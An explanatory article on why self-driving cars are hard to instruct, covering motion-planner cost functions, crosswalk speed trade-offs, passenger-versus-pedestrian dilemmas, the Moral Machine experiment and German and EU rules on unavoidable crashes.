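# Why self-driving cars are hard to instruct: passengers and pedestrians, journey time and safety, and "aggressive" driving across cultures

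## What does a self-driving car have to be told?

In a self-driving car, software decides when to brake, which lane to take and whether to let somebody else go first. Human drivers make the same decisions mostly without putting them into words, but software needs them either as numbers and rules that engineers write down or as patterns that a program extracts from recordings of driving. A statement of wanted behaviour counts as a specification when it is precise enough for somebody to judge whether a given piece of driving complies. "Drive carefully" is too vague to be a specification, unlike "Never exceed 30 km/h within 50 metres of a school".

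Self-driving cars already carry many paying passengers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates in 15 US markets and earlier in 2026 reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Its competitors Motional, Tesla and Zoox are also moving into more cities. Waymo currently carries passengers only on ordinary streets. California banned its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. It still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Private owners in North America and several other countries can also buy driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in which software steers, brakes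 and accelerates while a human supervises and stays responsible. Those systems need the same instructions, because the supervisor can only correct a choice that the software has already begun to make.

### How a planner chooses

The planner is the part of the software that chooses what the car does next. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide its work into three jobs. Route planning finds the streets to take. Behaviour planning chooses a manoeuvre, such as following the car in front, changing lanes or yielding (letting another road user go first). Trajectory planning works out the car's trajectory, which is its exact path over the next few seconds and its speed at each point along that path.

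Suppose a car is driving at 40 km/h, within the limit, on a city street. A person is standing at the kerb by a pedestrian crossing ahead and may step out.

The planner first needs a prediction. *Efficient Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles at Crosswalks* (Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues, 2020) uses only a pedestrian's position and speed to predict whether they will cross in the gap in traffic. The planner then needs candidate actions, such as holding a speed of 40, slowing to 30, or braking to a stop before the line. Real planners consider more than these three, and *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) illustrates its comparison of planners with fifteen proposals from each.

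Then the planner has to pick. Some candidates drop out because they break a hard constraint, a condition that a trajectory may not break whatever its other merits. The rest get a score from a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for things like delay, harsh braking and passing close to people, and the lowest total wins. Hu and colleagues write the whole problem in one line:

minimise Σ J(xᵢ, uᵢ) + J_N(x_N), subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) and xᵢ ∈ Ω_free

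Here xᵢ is the car's state (position, speed and so on) at step i, uᵢ is the steering and acceleration applied at that step, and f is the physics of the vehicle. Ω_free is the set of states in which the car touches nothing, so the last condition is a hard constraint against collisions. J is the cost function, and J_N is the cost of the final state. Engineers have good methods for solving problems of this form, but someone still has to decide what goes into J.

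The constraint is of limited help at the kerb, because a car on an empty road can only estimate the probability that someone will be in front of it in two seconds. Somebody has to decide how small that probability must be for the car to treat it as zero. Some designers prefer ranked rules to a single total score, so that saving time can never justify breaking a more important rule, but they still have to write the rules and rank them.

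Many newer systems learn from recordings of human driving, so nobody needs to write J for them, and the choices are in the data instead. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) describes one family of methods that treats expert driving as evidence of an underlying cost function and tries to recover that function. If the recorded drivers mostly drove past people at the kerb at 40, a car that imitates them well will do so too. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla vice-president, regards this as an advantage. In remarks quoted in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he argues that training on human data gives the cars human values. But Hu and colleagues point out that such systems are opaque, which makes it hard to check what they will do in an unusual case.

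### Three instructions, one kerb

In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2018), Thornton, Lewis and colleagues name safety, legality and mobility as the values that human drivers balance. As instructions, these become "be safe", "obey the law" and "make progress". Each sounds as if it should determine the car's speed at the kerb.

A self-driving car told only to "be safe" would have reason to keep slowing down until it was barely moving. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem et al., 2023) assumes that the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 6.5 metres per second squared. It would then need about 21 metres to stop from 40 km/h and just under 14 metres from 30 km/h. If a person steps out 15 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in time, while one travelling at 40 km/h hits them at about 31 km/h.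 By the same reasoning, 20 km/h is safer than 30.

Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car on a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, passing three parked recreational vehicles, any of which could hide a pedestrian. With no allowance for hidden people, the stretch took 16.8 seconds. With moderate assumptions (a pedestrian at walking pace, ordinary braking), it took 29.1 seconds, and the car slowed below walking speed at each vehicle. With extreme assumptions about running pedestrians, slow reactions and icy roads, it took 76.0 seconds. The instruction "be safe" doesn't specify which assumptions the car should use. Even the moderate ones leave some collisions possible, since people can run. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that the public, and not developers alone, should decide which of these accidents count as acceptable risk.

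Telling a self-driving car to obey the law gives it a speed limit but little guidance on how fast to drive below that limit. Graubohm and colleagues found a European requirement for "risk minimising behaviour" around pedestrians, hidden or visible, and a US federal policy that cars must "yield to pedestrians". Neither specifies a speed for a particular situation. The lawful speed may also depend on facts that the car has to guess, such as a pedestrian's age. German law generally allows drivers to trust an adult on the pavement to follow the rules, but not a child.

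The fastest way to "make progress" also depends on the prediction. If the person stays put, holding 40 loses no time. If the person steps out, then apart from the danger, an emergency stop probably loses more time than easing off would have. A car that stops for everybody near a crossing will sometimes wait for someone who is only finishing a phone call. Hu and colleagues reasonably list avoiding "excessive yielding" among the tasks of trajectory planning, but "excessive" has no number attached.

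### Why the crosswalk was harder than the trolley problem

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich joined engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research expecting to discuss trolley problems, thought experiments in which someone must choose who dies in an unavoidable crash. In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, he recalls his surprise that the group instead spent its lab meetings on how a self-driving car should approach a crosswalk, a question that had seemed easy.

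Self-driving cars are hard to instruct partly because people drive without thinking about how they do it. Drivers cope every day with poor visibility and with pedestrians whose intentions are unclear, but they can't necessarily describe how, and engineers need that description. Nobody knows what a pedestrian at the kerb will do, whereas the trolley problem has a short list of options with known outcomes. According to Himmelreich, any speed above walking pace leaves some chance of hitting a child who runs out at the last second. Walking pace is far too slow for a transport system, so somebody has to choose a speed that accepts some of that risk.

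The other reason is scale, because a fleet's settings apply at every crossing its cars use, not just those on one driver's routes. As Himmelreich puts it, "Algorithms become policy." Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If each ride passes only ten crossings, one setting applies to about half a million approaches a day.

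Not every philosopher accepts that this makes the trolley problem a distraction. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, Himmelreich's claim that such crashes will hardly ever occur: a car slow enough to make a considered choice can usually avoid the dilemma, and a car too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose. Keeling then models something very close to the kerb. There are two possible worlds, one in which the pedestrian steps out and one in which the pedestrian does not. Each action a leads to some outcome in each world ω. Each outcome has a moral value u, and the car has a degree of belief cr in each world. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value:

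Σ cr(ω) · u(outcome of a in ω)

Keeling argues that nobody can compute this sum until they have decided what u includes, and that imagined cases whose outcomes are certain are a good way to find out whether, for example, killing somebody is worse than letting them die.

This seems right, but it mostly helps with deciding what belongs in u. In the kerb case, the car also has to be told how many seconds of everyone's time to trade against how small a chance of an injury. A story in which somebody is certain to die whatever the car does is a poor source for that number.

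### Four sources of difficulty

The trouble at the kerb has several causes, and it is worth separating them because they call for different remedies.

Among other things, a self-driving car has to be told exactly what the words in a traffic rule mean. To code the rule "Yield to a pedestrian who is entering the crossing", for example, someone has to define "entering". *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) counts a pedestrian as entering from the moment they start to move towards the crosswalk, even if they are still on the pavement. Under this definition, a person standing still is not entering, so the car carries on at the speed limit. If another designer counted standing at the kerb and facing the road as "entering", their car would slow every time someone did that, and both designers could say that their cars yield.

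The planner also needs a figure for how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a collision, and "be safe but quick" doesn't include one. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h over the last 50 metres before a pedestrian adds about a second and a half to the journey. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of the person stepping out just when the lower speed would prevent a collision. A planner that adds up expected costs will slow down only if its cost function treats a collision as worse than 15,000 seconds of delay, a little over four hours. That looks absurdly low, but if the figure is raised to ten years, the car will slow for a chance of about 1 in 200 million, which means for practically everybody on the pavement.

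Engineers do write such figures down, but even then they may not know what driving the figures will produce. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes a planner for a crosswalk partly hidden by a parked vehicle. The planner received +100 for finishing the path, −50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian and −5 for exceeding 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h) when it could not see anyone crossing. Although finishing counted for more than failing to yield, the car drove in a way that Thornton called "too conservative". In a simulation with a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle, it slowed to about 2 metres per second, could no longer plan far enough ahead to steer round the obstacle, and got stuck. A simpler controller, which slowed only in proportion to how much of the scene it could not see, sped up again and narrowly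 missed the pedestrian.

Rules can also conflict. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put such a case to 18 experts from universities and industry. A self-driving car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the other lane, which is empty. The car can stay behind the cyclist and make the passenger late, squeeze past within its lane, or break the law by crossing the line. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the line. They were a small, hand-picked group, and their agreement doesn't make crossing the line legal, but it suggests that even specialists don't want a self-driving car to obey every rule.

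How engineers encode a double yellow line matters as much as whether they include it. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, likens rules in a planner to duty-based ethics and costs to consequentialism, and reports testing such design choices with a real car on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. If the line is a hard constraint, a car behind a broken-down lorry waits until the lorry moves, but if the line is a cost, the car crosses once the penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for crossing.

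Finally, expectations vary by place. In *What is the appropriate speed for an autonomous vehicle?*, Jiang, Worrall and Shan (2021) describe a controller they built that starts from the legal limit and lowers the speed to what is "socially acceptable" given how many pedestrians are nearby and how close they are. After trials in areas with few and with many encounters between cars and pedestrians, they concluded that different road environments need different driving schemes. A pedestrian at the kerb may take a slowing car as an invitation to walk if drivers there usually stop, but may wait for it to pass if they rarely do. Where stopping is rare, the driver behind may also not be ready for the car to brake.

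### Not knowing what is wanted, and failing to do it

A car can also drive badly when everyone agrees about what it should have done, such as staying out of a closed construction site. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into such sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 5 November three more drove into a construction zone, one of the two incidents that led to California's freeway ban, according to Kelety. In the other, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The cars needed to recognise a closure and respond to it, and debating values would not have helped with that.

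If the software mistakes a person at the kerb for a signpost and keeps driving at 40, it has a detection fault that needs repair. If it recognises the person, puts the chance of their stepping out at 2 per cent and keeps driving at 40 anyway, it may be doing what its designers told it to do, and any objection is to the instruction. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because designers also choose how sure the car must be that a shape is a person before it brakes.

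A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows why the difference matters. A child ran out from behind a tall SUV near an elementary school at drop-off time, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). By Waymo's account, the car detected the child as soon as the child came into view. Federal investigators want to know whether the car had used "appropriate caution" beforehand, and whether 17 mph was a responsible speed outside a school with children about and cars double-parked, according to HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal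 Probe*. Waymo's comparison appears to assume that the human driver would have approached at the same speed. If so, it is evidence about the car's braking, but not about whether the car approached with enough caution.

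## Should the car put its passengers before pedestrians?

At the kerb, the choice is between losing a few seconds and taking a small chance of hurting somebody. Much of the public argument about self-driving cars has been about a far rarer case where somebody is certain to die and the software determines who. "Protect the passengers" sounds like a complete instruction for that case.

Suppose a self-driving car is carrying one passenger along a road with a concrete barrier beside it. Two pedestrians step out, too close for the car to stop. It will kill them both unless it swerves into the barrier, which would kill the passenger. Call this the barrier case. In the pavement case, a fallen load blocks the car's lane instead. Hitting the load would kill the passenger, and the only way round is over the pavement, where the car would kill two people standing there.

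A car that always protects its passenger kills the two pedestrians in both cases. Some people could accept that in the barrier case, where the car only fails to turn away, but still be appalled by a car that drove onto the pavement.

### Four answers

People who want passengers to come first tend to appeal to trust. The passenger relies on a company to steer, often for money, and can't take over. Human drivers probably protect themselves by reflex, and few people blame them for it. But pedestrians never agreed to take on extra risk. If one company sells safety by moving danger onto people outside the car, its competitors have a reason to copy it, and their customers then lose some of the safety they paid for whenever they walk.

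Others would put pedestrians first because pedestrians did not create the risk. A car endangers people on foot far more than they endanger the people inside it, so on this view whoever benefits from the trip should bear its risks. This argument fits an adult who owns the car and chose the journey. It is weaker when the passenger is a six-year-old, or when a pedestrian runs out against a red light and so creates part of the risk.

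A car that minimises deaths swerves in the barrier case and stays in its lane in the pavement case. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three people involved has a 2 in 3 chance of dying if the car saves the passenger, and a 1 in 3 chance if it saves the pedestrians. People who don't yet know which of the three they will be therefore have a good reason to choose this rule. However, the rule would also make a car with four passengers swerve onto the pavement and kill one bystander to save them. It also assumes that the car can tell how many people each option will kill.

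The designers could also refuse to rank anybody. The car would then brake as hard as it can and steer only where that endangers no one. Nobody has to write down whose life counts for less, and the car's response doesn't depend on who the victims are, but the designers have still chosen a policy that they know will kill the pedestrians in the barrier case and the passenger in the pavement case.

If people are asked whether a car should save one passenger or two pedestrians, researchers can't tell whether they care about the number of people or about who created the risk, because both considerations favour the pedestrians. Asking about one passenger and one pedestrian separates the two considerations, because the numbers are equal.

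### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked people what a self-driving car should do and then whether they would buy it. The 2016 version in *Science* reports six online surveys of 1,928 US residents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

The first survey asked 182 people to weigh one passenger against ten pedestrians. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) puts a similar question to language models. In its version, the reader is alone in the car when ten people appear ahead, and can either hit a barrier and die or stay on course, unharmed, and kill all ten. In the original survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger. In the second survey, the researchers varied the number of pedestrians, and average approval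 fell to 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one. Most participants therefore seem to have been counting lives. If they had believed that pedestrians come first because they did not create the risk, they should also have approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

Participants were much less keen to buy the car they approved of. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated their likelihood of buying on a scale from 0 to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that would protect them and 19 for one that would sacrifice them for the greater good. The gap depended on who was in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the published results as showing that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths. It adds that this matters because the average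 car carries well under 1.5 people.

Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma. Everybody is safer if all cars minimise deaths, but each buyer is safer still in a car that protects its occupants while everyone else's minimises deaths. Regulation is the usual remedy for such dilemmas, but participants disliked it. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring passenger sacrifice and 21 with one.

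The researchers therefore warned that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of safer cars. Suppose, for example, that self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and that one of them would face the barrier case ten times a year. A rule that saves two people instead of one would save ten more lives a year. If the rule put off just over 1 per cent of buyers, it would do more harm than good.

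The surveys are weak evidence of what people will buy. Nobody could buy a self-driving car in 2015, and a real buyer would not be asked to imagine a relative dying in one. But the surveys do show that "do what people want" is an ambiguous instruction, because the same people gave different answers as citizens and as customers.

### Mercedes-Benz and "the one in the car"

In October 2016 Mercedes-Benz seemed to side openly with its customers. Christoph von Hugo, who managed its driver-assistance and active-safety systems, spoke to Michael Taylor of *Car and Driver* at the Paris motor show. Taylor reported that all the company's future self-driving cars would give priority to saving the people they carry, according to WGBH's *Carmakers question the future of the automobile the driver and the industry* (2016). "Save the one in the car," von Hugo told the magazine. Other outlets naturally inferred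 that bystanders would come second, among them Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*.

Von Hugo's argument was about uncertainty, and had less to do with loyalty than the headlines suggested. In the longer quotation in Slashdot's *When Mercedes-Benz Starts Selling Self-Driving Cars, It Will Prioritize Driver's Safety*, he argued that a car could sacrifice itself for people outside, but nobody knows what happens to those people afterwards, so the car should save the people it can definitely save. This argument doesn't reliably favour the passenger. A car has more information about its passenger than about a stranger, including the fact that the passenger has a seat belt, airbags and a crumple zone. In a real version of the barrier case, the passenger might well survive hitting the barrier, and the pedestrians would be much less likely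 to survive being hit by the car.

Mercedes soon withdrew the position. It told reporters that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words, and that his remarks were not company policy, according to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. Daimler, then its parent company, said in an official statement that neither programmers nor automated systems have the right to weigh human lives, and that German law does not allow a decision in favor of one person and against another.

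It is hard to tell how much of this was a misquotation. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* reported that the company's safety executives had told that magazine the same thing, which would make a mishearing less likely. But it printed the same sentences from von Hugo as *Car and Driver* did, so it may not be independent evidence. The correction replaced "passengers first" with "no ranking". A customer could learn from it which reasons the car would not use in the barrier case, but not what the car would do.

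Mercedes's later experience also suggests that customers cared about other things. Mercedes and BMW both won German approval for systems that drive the car in limited conditions and hand control back to the driver on request. Early in 2026 both companies announced that they were dropping these systems, citing high costs and low demand, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service. Most members of the public who ride in a self-driving car today hail it from a fleet. The company that buys the fleet also chooses the cars' settings, and passengers may never learn what they are.

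### What the Moral Machine measured

The best-known evidence on public opinion comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. Visitors saw pairs of outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and clicked on the one they preferred in each pair. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the data to test language models, gives an example. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it kills its passengers: a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman.

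A single answer to that question reveals very little. Someone who spares the group on the crossing may be favouring pedestrians, or children, or may have no objection to swerving. To get round this, Awad and colleagues varied the scenarios at random along nine factors and averaged over almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They published the results in *Nature* in 2018 as *The Moral Machine experiment*. SimBench's figure of 492,921 participants matches the number of people who also filled in an optional questionnaire about themselves.

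The statistic they estimated is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of a choice when one factor changes and the others stay constant. For passengers and pedestrians it is

AMCE = P(spared | pedestrians) − P(spared | passengers)

If exactly one of the two groups survives and respondents spare the pedestrians in a share p of their answers, the effect equals p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. An effect of 0 means an even split, and an effect of 1 means that everyone always spares the pedestrians.

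The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was about 0.1, a split of roughly 55 to 45. Only the preference for leaving the car on its course was weaker. The preference for sparing humans over pets was nearly 0.6, and the preferences for sparing more people over fewer and the young over the old were each about 0.5, a split of roughly 75 to 25. People crossing legally were preferred over those who weren't by about 0.35, as were people of high social status over people of low status. The preferences for sparing the physically fit and for sparing women over men were between 0.1 and 0.2. To judge by these answers, the question that worried Mercedes's customers and critics mattered far less to the public than how many people would die and how old they were.

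Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists largely of Latin American countries, plus France and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in more individualistic countries put more weight on the number of lives saved, people in richer countries with stronger rule of law were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status people more strongly.

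The preference for pedestrians over passengers was about equally weak in all three clusters. So although driving habits differ a great deal from place to place, this experiment offers little reason to make cars weigh passengers against pedestrians differently in each country.

### Objections to the experiment

Awad and colleagues conceded several obvious objections. Visitors to the website chose to take part and were not representative of their countries. The researchers accepted that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, although they thought the sample was fairly close to the people likely to use self-driving cars first. They also acknowledged that real cars would not know for certain who was a child or who would die, but argued that the experiment had to assume such certainty to stay manageable.

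Bigman and Gray raised a more damaging problem in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). The Moral Machine website made people choose one group or the other and gave them no way to ask for equal treatment. When Bigman and Gray's own studies offered that option, people overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore sex, age and social status. *Nature* published a reply from the Moral Machine researchers alongside the paper.

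Both results can be right, because someone may want the law to forbid cars to consider age and still pick the child when a website makes them choose. But a designer needs to know whether the car should use age at all before asking whether it should favour the young or the old, and only Bigman and Gray asked that first question. Their result is therefore better evidence about what to write into a specification, at least for sex, age and status. It is weaker evidence about how the number of people at risk should count, since a person who wants everyone's life to count equally may well want the car to save two people instead of one.

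De Freitas and colleagues doubted this whole approach in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021). Like Himmelreich, they argued that such dilemmas are very rare, and added that a car could not reliably recognise that it was in one or carry out the chosen response. They would rather test whether a car shows common sense in traffic. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had answered an earlier form of this objection in 2019 by pointing to bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles. Drivers with bull bars never choose between two named people, but across many crashes the bars protect occupants at the expense of pedestrians. This is a good reply, but it only defends asking how cars distribute small risks, while the Moral Machine's questions were about deaths that were certain.

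Researchers are now applying the results to language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* gave each standard model 10,000 scenarios and measured the distance between the model's nine effects and the human ones, treating a shorter distance as better alignment. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) uses the same nine factors.

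That yardstick can penalize a model for following German and EU law. A model that follows the law by giving no weight to age, sex, fitness or status, but matches the human answers on species, numbers, legality, intervention and the passenger-pedestrian factor, is about 0.6 away from the human average, using the rounded figures above. A model that copies the human preference for rich pedestrians can have a distance of zero.

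### The German ethics rules

The German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which first met on 30 September 2016, shortly before von Hugo's remarks appeared. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research. Its June 2017 report contains twenty rules. These are non-binding recommendations (Bird & Bird, *Guidance notes on automated driving published*, 2017).

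Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The Commission thought nobody could standardise or program these choices in an ethically unquestionable way. It noted that a human driver who kills one person to save several breaks the law but is not necessarily culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing the circumstances, whereas a programmer would have to make it in advance for everybody.

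Rule 9 bears directly on the barrier case, and it has four parts:

- The car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who help to create the risks of travel must not sacrifice "non-involved parties".

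In the pavement case, the car clearly must not drive into bystanders to save its passenger, because they have nothing to do with the journey. This holds even with four passengers and only one bystander, because that would offset one life against four.

The barrier case is much harder. The ban on offsetting means that the car may not kill its passenger merely because more people would survive. The Commission also denied that a car's user has any duty to die for others, so staying in the lane looks permissible. But the passenger is taking part in the journey and so presumably helps to create its risks. If the pedestrians count as "non-involved", a car that drives into them to spare the passenger seems to do what the fourth part forbids. The rules do not define "non-involved". The term clearly covers somebody standing on the pavement, but it is unclear whether it covers somebody who has just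 walked into the road.

The permission to reduce injuries in general doesn't resolve this, because the Commission said such programming could be justified only if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. The report compares this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but is in everyone's interest as long as nobody knows who will be harmed.

Whether a rule of swerving in the barrier case meets that condition depends on how people travel. Let q be the probability that a given person, if caught in such a crash, is the passenger. That person dies with probability 1 − q if cars stay in their lanes and with probability q if cars swerve, so swerving is in their interest only if q is below one half. Somebody who mostly walks gains from the rule, but for a commuter who rides everywhere and has a q of 0.9, it raises the chance of dying in such a crash from 10 to 90 per cent.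 The vaccination argument works only for people who don't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian, and many people have a fair idea which is more likely.

The Commission's caution draws on a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not use innocent people merely as a means of saving others. The Commission followed that reasoning but could not agree how far it extended. It thought that if several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save, choosing the course with the fewest deaths might be reasonable, and it asked for further study. This possible exception would not apply to the barrier case, because the passenger is in no danger until the car swerves.

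### What became law

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned only some of this into law. It requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, it must take account of what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, it may not give some lives more weight than others because of personal characteristics. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), sets out these conditions, and the Library of Congress (2021) describes the enacted law in the same terms.

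The clause doesn't cover offsetting victims or people who are not involved. Its priority of life over property doesn't settle the barrier case, because there are lives on both sides. Nor does the ban on considering personal characteristics, since being one of two people is not a characteristic of either person. The duty to reduce harm might favour swerving, but a car that stayed in its lane would not obviously break the law.

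The law firm CMS similarly concludes in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the law does not explicitly prohibit "quantitative assessments", which would include counting the people at risk. But such assessments may still be illegal. In its explanation of the bill, the government said that any rule for such dilemmas must respect the constitutional rights to human dignity and life, and the airliner judgment rested on those rights. The government also thought that rules for individual dilemmas would always have gaps, and preferred a general framework for programming. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes of the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas, which seems fair.

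A 2022 ordinance supplied some of what was missing. According to the text on the legal reference site Verkehrslexikon, a self-driving car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by an evasive manoeuvre that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. Hitting the barrier would endanger the passenger, so the ordinance does not require the car to swerve. The ordinance also covers a case much like the pavement one, in which the car can save its occupants only by endangering the lives of others. In that case, the car may not give protecting those people lower priority than protecting its occupants. It therefore may not put its passengers first, but it may treat everyone equally or put people outside first.

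The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, uses similar language. It bans weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also forbids manufacturers to prioritise protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it. Unlike the German ordinance, it does not limit this second ban to manoeuvres that save the occupants, so it also covers the barrier case.

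Even so, the regulation doesn't determine what the car should do in this case. A car breaks the regulation if it stays in its lane because its software values the passenger more, but it probably complies if it stays because it never swerves towards anything solid, although the same two people die either way. An inspector could not tell from the crash which reason applied and would need to know how the software reached its decision. If the planner learned from recordings of human drivers, who may well favour themselves, the inspector might find no written preference.

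The EU clause is also narrower in practice than it sounds. It does not apply to driver-assistance systems, and type approval for fully automated vehicles began as a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year in the Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit, starting with automated parking, and left the clauses on unavoidable harm as they were. For automated parking, it set a maximum speed of 30 km/h and required the vehicle to avoid all collisions with anyone in its path. A regulator can reasonably require that a car moving at parking speeds never has to choose between its passengers and pedestrians.

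### What a ban on personal characteristics leaves open

A manufacturer that wants to obey these texts still has to decide whether the number of people at risk matters. With one passenger and two pedestrians, treating people equally might mean saving the two, or it might mean ignoring the numbers. With four passengers and one bystander, the German ethics rules forbid the car to mount the pavement, but the EU regulation doesn't clearly do so. It forbids ranking the bystander below the passengers, and a manufacturer could argue that saving four people rather than one involves no such ranking.

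Neither the German act nor the EU regulation expressly rules out designing a car to consider fault, either. Crossing against a red light is something a person does, so it is probably not a personal characteristic. In the Moral Machine, whether pedestrians were crossing legally affected people's choices more than three times as much as whether someone was a passenger or a pedestrian. But a designer who gave it weight would be letting a car impose something close to a death penalty for jaywalking.

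Under the EU regulation, the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. The natural reading is that pedestrians count as more vulnerable than passengers because they have no airbag. Suppose, for illustration, that the passenger has a 5 per cent chance of dying if the car swerves into a barrier, and each of two pedestrians has a 25 per cent chance of dying if it stays on course. Swerving then leads to 0.05 expected deaths and staying on course to 0.5. Swerving would still be better with only one pedestrian.

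But children and frail people are more vulnerable than healthy adults, and German lawmakers gave age and physical constitution as examples of forbidden grounds. A car approaching a kerb has good reason to slow down more for a child than for an adult, because the child is more likely to run out. Once a death is unavoidable, the car must ignore that difference. The car can only estimate the probability that a death is unavoidable, so somebody has to decide how high that probability must be before the car stops taking age into account.

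Some of the largest markets have no such clause. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 relies on a general standard of careful and competent driving and does not specify whom a car should protect when harm is unavoidable. In the United States, the federal road safety agency included ethical considerations in its 2016 voluntary guidance for manufacturers but removed them from the 2017 edition. No federal safety standard has replaced them. A company could therefore have its cars put passengers first without breaking any federal rule on the subject, though it might have to justify that choice to a jury.

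## How does ordinary driving share risk between passengers and people outside?

Drivers decide how much room to leave a cyclist every time they overtake one, though they almost never meet the barrier case. Moving 30 centimetres further from the cyclist makes the cyclist a little safer but brings the car 30 centimetres closer to oncoming traffic. IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, points out that everyday decisions, such as how much room to leave or when to brake, implicitly expose some road users to more risk than others. Braking hard protects whoever is in front of the car, but it can injure the passenger's neck and give a motorcyclist behind too little time to react. A manufacturer can therefore favour its passengers without writing a rule that ranks people, just as a driver can by fitting bull bars.

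Engineers usually define the risk to a person as the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the injury. On a severity scale from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (the worst injury), a 1 in 1,000 chance of a 0.5 injury is the same risk as a 1 in 200 chance of a 0.1 injury.

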